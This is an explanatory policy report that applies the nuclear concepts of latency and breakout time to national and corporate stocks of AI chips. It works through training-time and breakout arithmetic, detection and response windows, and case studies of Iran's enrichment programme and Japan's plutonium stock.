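# Nuclear latency and breakout time applied to stocks of AI chips

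## What nuclear latency and breakout time mean, and how they carry over to AI chips

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technology, material and expertise to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not built them. Breakout time measures only how long such a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. AI policy researchers have begun to ask similar questions about the specialised chips used to train AI models. A state or company with a large stock of these chips may have no dangerous model today but could train one within months if it chose to.

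In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives the standard form of the nuclear question: how quickly could a government develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from the expertise and technology it already has? The answer matters for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them but may leave on ninety days' notice. Whether that is enough warning depends on how fast the departing state could build a weapon. The answer also matters for disarmament, because a world without nuclear weapons would be far less stable if disarmed states could rearm in five days than if they needed five years.

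### Material, latency and the threshold

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning atoms that neutrons of any energy can split. The main fissile materials used are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises this share, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 4 or 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent (Samore 2022, *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*). Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel.

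The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA (2022) glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more).

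Estimates of nuclear latency go badly wrong when they ignore access to fissile material, and Sagan's chapter gives examples. In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to build a bomb if they had the fissile material. Others repeated the number without the condition. One academic dataset scored countries on indicators such as nitric acid production, car assembly and research reactors. For 2001 it ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. An index of latency has to track the ingredient that is hard to get. It is an open question whether chips are that ingredient for AI, as enriched uranium is for a bomb, or whether they are more like nitric acid, which is easier to get.

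How quickly a state could build a nuclear weapon depends heavily on what it already has. A 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, which Sagan reviews, sorted states without nuclear weapons on this basis. It estimated that nine states with full access to fissile material could build and test a weapon within a year, that fifteen with a reactor but no separated material would need four years, mostly to build a reprocessing plant, and that the rest would need at least six. These were engineering estimates based on American experience, and Sagan doubts that any such general measure can work, because states at the same technical level differ in organisation and politics. In the 1960s, for example, Egypt's president Nasser kept his country's weapons programme short of money partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival, a source of delay that an inventory of equipment would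 not reveal.

Intention is separate from capability, and the vocabulary for it is not settled. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, defines latency as capability, whether or not the state wants a bomb, and hedging as a strategy of keeping the weapons option open, which combines latency with intent. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve "latency" for capability that accumulates without any plan for weapons.

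A threshold state is at the far end of the progression, with latency so advanced that mainly a political decision separates it from a weapon. Levite and Dalton define it as able to produce at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of that decision, though they concede that nuclear analysts have no agreed definition. Eisenstadt treats the threshold as a spectrum. Levite and Dalton compare the whole progression to climbing a mountain. On the lower slopes, an onlooker cannot tell casual walkers from climbers bound for the summit. A hedging state has bought equipment and reached the first cliffs. A threshold state is in a camp just below the peak, where staying is possible but burdensome and others may try to force it up or down.

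Many states develop some ability to build nuclear weapons but stop before building one. Japan, for example, has a large stock of plutonium and no weapon. According to a book review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts thirteen countries that reached partial latency, ten that reached full latency, and another ten that built weapons. Latency can also be useful in itself. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Fuhrmann quotes a Yugoslav general who warned in 1977 that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anybody attacked it.

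### Breakout in the open and breakout in secret

*Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) distinguishes the legal sense of "breakout" from the technical one. A state breaks out in the legal sense when it abandons its commitments under the NPT, and in the technical sense when it gains the capability for a weapon before diplomacy or force can stop it.

Breakout time, which belongs to the technical sense of latency, is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one device, usually 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The state must then turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile or aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, these steps would take several months or longer. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran's target of a breakout time of at least a year therefore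 referred to producing the material, not to building a weapon.

The figure, the most quoted in the field, also assumes a route that governments have mostly avoided, an open dash at declared sites that inspectors visit. Samore considers this an unlikely choice, since inspectors would soon notice and the state would then face sanctions or air strikes before its bomb was finished. The alternative is covert breakout, called "sneak-out" in nuclear writing, which means producing the material at undeclared sites. Eisenstadt lists Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran as states that tried this and were caught before they succeeded. Of these, only North Korea later broke out openly, by leaving the treaty. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), no past violator brazenly tried to divert declared material while inspectors were monitoring it. Inspections may be part of the reason, because they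 push cheating to undeclared sites.

Samore describes another pattern, "creep-out", in which a state gradually expands its capacity at declared sites under inspection. The state has not broken out, but each expansion shortens the time a breakout would take if it decided on one. Steadily buying AI chips for ordinary business has a similar effect, whatever the buyer's motive.

### Chips, training and weights

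An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Frontier developers, those with the most capable models, link many thousands of these chips in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing speed. An actor's compute stock is the set of AI chips it already holds and can power and connect, which excludes chips in a warehouse with no electricity supply.

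One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of the size of a training run. Chips never work at their full rated speed for a whole run, since they wait for data and for each other, and the share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. The length of a run then follows from a simple division:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

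An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, a thousand of them perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second and complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, image or code across a very large body of data. This stage has traditionally taken most of the computation. Post-training then uses examples, feedback and practice problems to train the model to follow instructions, reason through hard questions or carry out long tasks. Both stages adjust the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it. Running a trained model is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

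Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that the same chips can be used to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. A company with a large inference business therefore also has a large potential training cluster, provided the connections between its chips are fast enough.

### The same question for AI

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask how long an actor would need for key AI activities, given different starting capabilities. This is in effect Sagan's question applied to AI. Their examples are producing AI chips domestically, building a data centre and reaching a particular level of model capability. The last matters most for an actor that already has its chips. AI breakout time is the time between such an actor's decision to seek a dangerous model and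 its having one. Unlike nuclear breakout time, which ends when the actor has the material for a weapon, it runs until the model is finished, so "one year" for Iran and "one year" for a chip owner would not measure the same thing.

An estimate of breakout time is of little use unless it specifies the actor's starting point. Staff and existing models can matter as much as the size of the compute stock. A developer with a strong pre-trained model may need only some further post-training. A ministry with the same chips but no experienced engineers has to find people, data and working code before the division above applies. It might save time by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. These differences in starting point parallel Wohlstetter's sorting of states, and Sagan's objection also applies, because two actors with equal stocks will not necessarily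 take equal time.

The estimate also needs an end point, which is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. "Dangerous" could mean that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or take over AI research itself, and these capabilities may emerge at different scales of training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They set these limits low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Some existing models already exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The limit is therefore a precaution, and the time an actor would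 need to reach it is not the time to a catastrophe. Gan instead uses a relative end point, the capability at which the leading country has paused. This is easier to define, but it measures the loss of a lead rather than danger.

An open breakout would use known data centres, while a covert one would need chips, power and cooling that nobody else has on record. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, so even a small hidden cluster would be a violation. Without such an agreement, there is no commitment to break, so breakout in Henderson's legal sense has no meaning for AI.

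An agreement would probably also let states withdraw lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much notice a departing state should give, and notes that four months would be at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier survey. With notice, other states would know about the departure without having to detect it. But notice delays the forbidden training only if the departing state waits for the period to end, and its developers could still prepare their data and code in the meantime.

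### Why the length of the interval matters

A breakout time is neither long nor short in itself. It has to be set against what other governments can do while the clock runs. Detection time is the time from the start of a breakout to its discovery by others, and response time is what they then need to stop it or offset it. The condition for a useful response is:

detection time + response time < breakout time

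Suppose a state would need six months to train a dangerous model, and its rivals would need four months after discovering the project to confirm the evidence, agree among themselves and act. The response window, which is breakout time minus response time, is two months. If the rivals discover the project after six weeks, they finish with two weeks to spare. If they discover it after three months, they finish a month late. If better methods cut the breakout time by a third, to four months, the window shrinks to zero, and the rivals would have no margin even if they discovered the project on the first day. Small errors in estimating breakout time can therefore lead to large errors in judging whether an agreement is safe.

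Gan's formal model uses the same subtraction, taking the time a follower needs to catch up with a paused leader and subtracting the delay before the leader can act. Nuclear inspectors reason in a similar way. The IAEA uses "detection time" to mean the time available for detection, so it is a deadline rather than a measure of how long detection actually takes. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this deadline should roughly match the conversion time, which is the time a state needs to turn diverted material into finished metal components for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates cautiously assume that the state has its plants ready and has already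 built and tested the non-nuclear parts. Even so, if inspectors only just met the deadline, other governments would have very little time to act, because the state would only have to transport the material and assemble the device.

How well these concepts carry over to AI depends on three differences that no formula removes. First, nuclear inspectors work from an agreed quantity, and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will matter as much in ten years as it does now. AI has no agreed quantity, and if governments settled on one, algorithmic progress (improvement in methods and data that lowers the computation needed for a given capability) would soon make it out of date. Second, permitted and forbidden uses are harder to tell apart with chips. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, and the Wilson Center traces nuclear latency itself to this fact. But uranium enriched above 20 per cent has few legitimate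 peaceful uses, as Levite and Dalton note, whereas a chip that answered customers' questions yesterday can train a forbidden model today and look the same. Third, anyone who holds a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer has published them, skips the training run and needs only enough chips for inference.

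## Iran: how a breakout time is calculated and what it leaves out

Governments have argued over Iran's breakout time for more than a decade, and in 2015 they built an international agreement around it. Official estimates after the agreement have ranged from a year to less than a week. Since June 2025, inspectors have lacked the information to check any of them.

### Work divided by capacity

Calculating a breakout time requires knowing how much enrichment work a state still has to do to obtain one significant quantity, and how much its centrifuges can do in a year.

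breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Analysts measure enrichment work in separative work units. Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote in 2015 that turning natural uranium into one significant quantity takes about 5,000 units, and that Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first model, the IR-1. If each machine does one unit a year, a rate rounded for simplicity, the work takes 5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 of a year, or between six and seven months.

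Breakout time is calculated with the same kind of division as training time, with centrifuges in place of chips. But few states would start from natural uranium, and any uranium a state has already enriched reduces the work left to do, as a pre-trained model does in AI.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share by removing the other atoms. To reach 4 per cent, the centrifuges must remove about 825 atoms. Going from 4 to 20 per cent means removing another 140, from 20 to 60 per cent about 23, and from 60 to 90 per cent only 4. The work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it declines in a similar way. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), about 90 per cent of the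 work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium is already done by the time it reaches 20 per cent. With enough 20 per cent uranium in stock, the 9,000 centrifuges would have about 500 units of work left to do, which would take them roughly three weeks.

Published estimates also depend on analysts' judgments about how fast Iran could rearrange its centrifuges for higher enrichment, how many would break, how many more it could install during a breakout, and how much material it would waste. Analysts often assume the worst case. The IR-1's performance is fairly well known from a decade of inspection reports, and the United States reportedly ran a set of its own to check. Iran's newer models have no such public record, so estimates became less certain as Iran came to rely on them.

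### Working back from twelve months

The negotiators of the 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), wanted a breakout time of about a year and used the division in reverse to find limits that would produce it. The Arms Control Association gives the figures for before and after the deal.

| | Before the interim deal of 2013 | Under the JCPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent, for 15 years |
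| Stock | About 200 kg of uranium gas at 20 per cent, plus enough at 3.67 per cent for about six weapons after further enrichment | 300 kg of uranium gas at 3.67 per cent, for 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | More than 10,000 IR-1s | 5,060 IR-1s, for 10 years |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | About 12 months |

The limits on enrichment level and stock kept the remaining work high. Three hundred kilograms of gas at 3.67 per cent contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would still have had to do most of the 5,000 units of work. The limit on centrifuges kept capacity low. At one unit per machine per year, 5,060 centrifuges would need just under a year to do 5,000 units. The official calculation was more elaborate, but this rough one shows why all the limits had to apply at once. With a bomb's worth of 20 per cent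 uranium in store, the same 5,060 machines would have needed only about five weeks.

The limits also depended on inspection, because Iran could have shortened its breakout time by installing more centrifuges once a breakout was under way. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argues that inspectors could hardly miss 13,000 extra centrifuges, and that installing them or expelling the inspectors would prompt an immediate response.

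Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council at the time, later wrote that a year was meant to leave enough time for an international response. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes Wolfsthal, as well as a State Department official who called breakout time useful for setting negotiating goals and "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Critics then complained that the deal provided a breakout time of only twelve months, and only for the first decade. Some proposals for pausing AI development borrow the method of working back from a target time, and use it to set limits on chips.

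### From twelve months to one week

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed its limits in steps it announced to the IAEA beforehand. By June 2020 Iran held 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, and the Arms Control Association reported breakout estimates of three to six months. In April 2021 Iran started enriching to 60 per cent, which brings uranium most of the remaining way to weapons grade.

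In March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in July 2024 that it was probably one to two weeks (cited in Brewer, *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, 2026). In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged it to be "probably less than one week".

The estimate thus hardly changed for three years, while the programme kept growing. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the June 2025 attacks, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Because breakout time measures only the wait for the first bomb's worth of material, it is almost the same for a state with enough for one weapon as for a state with enough for ten. Once it had fallen to a week, it was of little use for tracking what Iran was doing.

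Returning to the limits in the JCPOA would not have restored Iran's one-year breakout time. Iran could have diluted or exported its uranium and removed its centrifuges, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned, and the negotiators had set the limits on equipment and material for a lower level of skill. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, singled out the experience with 60 per cent enrichment and with advanced centrifuges. State Department officials agreed that a return to every limit would have produced a breakout time of less than twelve months.

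### What the number leaves out

Breakout time covers only producing the uranium, after which Iran would still have had to build a weapon. Published estimates of how long building one would take vary far more than those for the uranium. The latest estimates for Iran before the attacks come from CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, written soon after the June 2025 strikes, and Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

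| Estimate | What it times | Length | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 2015 | Weapon work without the uranium | One year | Congressional Research Service |
| Israeli assessment, leaked June 2020 | A bomb | About two years | Arms Control Association |
| State Department, April 2022 | Weapon work without the uranium | About one year | Congressional Research Service |
| General Mark Milley, March 2023 | "An actual nuclear weapon" | Several months | Congressional Research Service |
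| US intelligence, before June 2025 | Uranium and a bomb | Three to six months | Reuters |
| US intelligence, before June 2025 | A deliverable weapon, once the uranium is ready | At least three months | CSIS |
| Mossad, before June 2025 | A crude device | 15 days | CSIS |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of end point. According to CSIS, American analysts tend to estimate the time to a weapon that a missile can deliver, whereas Israeli analysts estimate the time to a first rudimentary device. Other differences are harder to explain. Milley, then the most senior US military officer, did not give the assumptions behind his estimate of "several months", and part of the fall in estimates after 2022 may reflect research that Iran had done in the meantime.

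How far the two intervals overlap matters as much as how long they are. In 2015 US intelligence assumed that Iran would enrich uranium and work on the weapon at the same time, and that each would take about a year, so the whole project would also take about a year. By spring 2022 the breakout time had dropped to a week, but the State Department still put the weapon work at about a year. By the government's own estimates, a roughly fiftyfold fall in breakout time had hardly changed how soon Iran could finish a bomb. It had reduced how much of the project outsiders could watch, because enrichment took place in plants that inspectors visited, while weapon work, as the Arms Control Association points out, is easier to hide and its progress harder to measure. Just as faster enrichment did not shorten the weapon work, extra chips do little for an AI developer that is still looking for staff or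 data.

A single bomb would also have been of doubtful use to Iran. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that Iran would have to test a device before anyone believed in it. If Iran had material for only one, the test would reveal its intentions and leave it without a weapon. A sensible planner would therefore wait for enough material for several bombs, which takes longer and gives others more time to notice. At 2015 stock levels, this made the official breakout time too short. The objection mattered much less by 2025, when Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for ten bombs.

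Covert breakout is a more serious omission, because it could make the official figure irrelevant. The twelve-month estimate covered only declared plants, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, called the focus on breakout at declared sites a distraction. It pointed out that Iran had secretly built both of its enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, and had declared them only after Western intelligence agencies exposed them. From early 2021 Iran also stopped the IAEA from monitoring its production of centrifuges, so the agency did not know how many machines existed outside the declared plants. The enrichment capacity used as the divisor in the calculation was therefore a minimum. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production of weapons material, according to the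 October 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper.

The calculation also leaves out the risk of discovery. A state might be able to finish in a week and still judge the attempt too dangerous. American and IAEA officials repeatedly said that they could detect a breakout at either declared or secret sites. But even immediate detection would not let a government stop a one-week breakout if it needed more than a week to respond. That government would have to rely on the extra months needed to build a weapon, or act before the breakout began.

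Breakout time is also a poor guide to intent. Iran's fell by half or more during the year to June 2020, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that the country's leaders had moved towards building a bomb. In 2025, when the breakout time was under a week, US intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building a bomb and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In July 2024, however, the US intelligence agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed for a testable device.

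### Threshold status as an asset, then a liability

Iran was a threshold state by any of the American estimates from 2025. Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines how much this status helped Iran during the regional war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. The study relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with officials, so Brewer infers what Iranian leaders thought from what they said and did.

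For about six months, Iran's leaders seem to have regarded the nuclear programme as an asset. Iranian-backed militias attacked US forces more than 170 times by early February 2024, and Washington was slow to retaliate. The United States also held back from censuring Iran at the IAEA's board in November 2023 and March 2024. Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. Brewer attributes US restraint only partly to the nuclear threat, because the Biden administration already wanted to stop the war from spreading and was therefore easy to deter.

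Iran's threats became explicit in April 2024. Israel had struck the Iranian consulate in Syria, and in response Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. Before Israel responded, the officer responsible for defending Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel then hit only air-defence equipment near one of the sites, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked.

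Over the next six months Iran lost much of what protected the programme. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. In October Israeli aircraft eliminated Iran's best air defences and damaged its missile production. Although the danger of an attack was greater than in April, Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats, which Brewer takes as a sign that they had come to see such threats as inviting an attack. Meanwhile Iranian scientists were quietly doing research that would shorten the time needed to build a weapon. American and Israeli intelligence detected this research, which became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

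Israel's large strikes of October 2024 fit this account less well, because they spared the enrichment plants, which might mean that the threat of an Iranian bomb was still deterring Israel. Brewer instead attributes the restraint to American pressure, and notes that Israel did strike the plants eight months later, when a different US administration did not object. That is plausible, but by then Iran had also lost its air defences and its work on weapons had gone further.

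Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. Under Fuhrmann's theory, Iran should have been a favourable case for deterrence without weapons, because it could make fissile material, had a great deal at stake and had not clearly committed itself to a bomb. But its conventional forces were collapsing in the same months, and a single case is not enough to separate the two causes. Brewer's explanation depends on both, since the programme was advanced enough to alarm Iran's enemies and exposed enough for them to attack.

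### What the attacks did to the estimates

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* records three conflicting early estimates of the delay. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated many years and the Pentagon one to two years, while the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

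CSIS estimated Iran's breakout time in two cases, and the results depended heavily on the uranium stock. If Iran could still reach its 60 per cent uranium and had centrifuges in storage, breakout would take roughly one to three months. Nearly all of that time would be spent setting up the centrifuges, which could then enrich enough uranium for a first bomb in five to ten days. If the strikes had destroyed or buried the more highly enriched uranium, Iran would have to start again from low-enriched material and rebuild more of its capacity, which would take at least six to twelve months. CSIS called any such estimate highly speculative.

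In February 2026 the US envoy Steve Witkoff said that Iran was about a week away from having enough material for a bomb (The Washington Times, 2026). A week had been the estimate when Iran's enrichment plants were running. In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Without working centrifuges, Iran could not enrich its stock from 60 to 90 per cent in a week. Witkoff's figure could have been right only if Iran had a secret enrichment plant, and no government had published evidence of one.

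Days after that remark, on 28 February, Israel and the United States began a much larger war, which paused with a ceasefire in April. The war had little effect on the nuclear timeline. According to Reuters' sources, US intelligence estimated before June 2025 that Iran would need three to six months to finish a weapon, raised the estimate to nine months to a year afterwards, and had not changed it by May 2026. The new campaign had concentrated on Iran's leadership and conventional forces, and the enriched uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, thought that the killing of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that a bomb would work, which is difficult to express in months.

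The attacks also ended the monitoring that the earlier estimates relied on. Until June 2025 inspectors regularly visited Natanz and Fordow and reported no diversion of uranium. Iran has not let them back into any of the bombed sites since. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) states that by June 2026 the agency could not report the size, location or chemical form of the enriched stock, or the condition of the centrifuges. The agency believes that about half of the 60 per cent uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but has been unable to confirm this. The figure of 440.9 kilograms, which officials and journalists still quote, is therefore an estimate of what existed in June 2025.

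Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, which no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the following day, when the bombing began. According to a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Later that month, Grossi told the agency's board that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Inspectors now know neither how much enrichment work remains nor how much capacity Iran has to do it. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also left outsiders much less able to estimate it or to notice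 if Iran began a breakout.

Diplomacy has not restored that knowledge. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, but the follow-up talks ended in August without a deal (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). By November, large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, and the secretary of Iran's security council was refusing to send any enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026).

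Iran's intent may also have shifted. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that military action would only delay the programme and might push Iran towards a bomb as protection against further strikes. US intelligence agencies now believe that Mojtaba Khamenei, his father's successor as supreme leader, is more interested in acquiring a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to a New York Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*.

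## Japan: a large plutonium stock and no weapon

Breakout time is the time needed to obtain weapons material. Japan's is close to zero because it already has enough separated plutonium for more than a thousand bombs, though it has never built one. Like a company that already owns its AI chips, Japan has the scarce input, so the time it would need to build a weapon depends on the remaining steps.

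### The stock and the Rokkasho plant

At the end of 2025 Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office. Only 9.9 tonnes of it was in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), where plants had reprocessed spent fuel for Japanese power companies. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as one significant quantity, so the stock in Japan amounts to about 1,240 of them. The plutonium in Europe would be of little use in a breakout, since Britain and France would presumably refuse to ship it.

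Most of the plutonium in Japan is in mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides used as reactor fuel. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium is fissile, because it comes from power reactors, whereas weapons programmes prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (2026) describes the whole stock as weapons-grade, which the official figures contradict. Power-reactor plutonium makes a bomb harder to design, but the US Department of Energy stated in 1997 that it can be used in weapons, and the IAEA applies the same 8-kilogram threshold to it as to weapons-grade plutonium.

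Japan plans to separate more plutonium at Rokkasho, in the north of the country. Construction of the reprocessing plant there began in 1993 and was due to end in 1997. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) that the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has since postponed completion 27 times, at first mainly because of faulty equipment and more recently because of the stricter safety review after the Fukushima accident. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, and the governor of the prefecture expects the company to miss it. In September 2026 the company was still preparing an amended application for approval of the plant's detailed design, according to the record of a Nuclear Regulation Authority review meeting, *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026).

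If the plant does open on time, it should separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and 3.2 tonnes (400 significant quantities) a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The delay of almost thirty years has probably made little difference to how soon Japan could have a first bomb, because that bomb would need less than a thousandth of the plutonium already in the country. More plutonium would let Japan make more bombs but wouldn't speed up the first. By contrast, doubling the number of AI chips roughly halves the length of a training run, as long as the connections between them are fast enough.

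### From months to years

Japan could also use uranium. Its commercial enrichment plant, on the same site, had one group of centrifuges running in early 2026, with a capacity of 150,000 separative work units a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Once engineers had rearranged the centrifuges for high enrichment, the plant could produce one significant quantity every twelve days, at about 5,000 units each. Blinken's 2024 estimate for Iran was one to two weeks, so the two countries were about equally close to a bomb by the measure that caused so much alarm about Iran.

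Estimates of the time to an actual weapon are much longer. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the Korea Economic Institute that Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year, and that a plutonium weapon would probably take up to two years. An internal Japanese government study, which the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported in December 2006, estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years. By contrast, the IAEA estimates that plutonium oxide or MOX could be converted into finished metal bomb components in one to three weeks.

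These estimates cover different amounts of work. The IAEA's covers only the nuclear core and treats all other preparations as complete, whereas Hecker's include those preparations. The 2006 study's estimate is for a warhead small enough for a missile, which is harder to make than a device that merely explodes.

Hecker expects the plutonium weapon to take longer, even though Japan already has the plutonium and would have to make the highly enriched uranium. The likely reason is that a plutonium bomb is harder to design. A uranium bomb can be a simple gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. In a gun, plutonium would start its chain reaction too early and blow itself apart with little force, so a plutonium bomb needs explosives that compress the core evenly from all sides within microseconds. The United States dropped its uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, but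 it tested the plutonium design first. Japan would face the same choice, and a test would need a site and be hard to hide. Delivery would be easier, because Japan already has fighter aircraft and satellite launchers whose technology overlaps with that of ballistic missiles.

Legal and political obstacles are harder to express in months. The Atomic Energy Basic Act restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and leaving the NPT requires ninety days' notice. A government in a hurry could do the technical work while it changed the law and waited out the notice period, or it could ignore both requirements. Rokkasho shows how slowly a large Japanese nuclear project can go, but it has had to satisfy a civilian safety regulator, and an emergency weapons programme might not have to.

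### Conversion time and inspection intervals

The IAEA uses conversion time, the time needed to turn diverted material into metal bomb components, to decide how often to inspect. For each form of material, it sets a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. Its safeguards glossary gives these values.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
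|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in other forms, including MOX | One to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

The goal matches the longest conversion time for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, but exceeds it for Japan's MOX. If someone removed MOX powder the day after a monthly inspection, they could finish the components a week or more before the inspectors returned. Cameras and seals reduce this risk between visits. The IAEA can also set longer goals for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. According to the Cabinet Office, the IAEA reached that conclusion again for Japan in June 2026.

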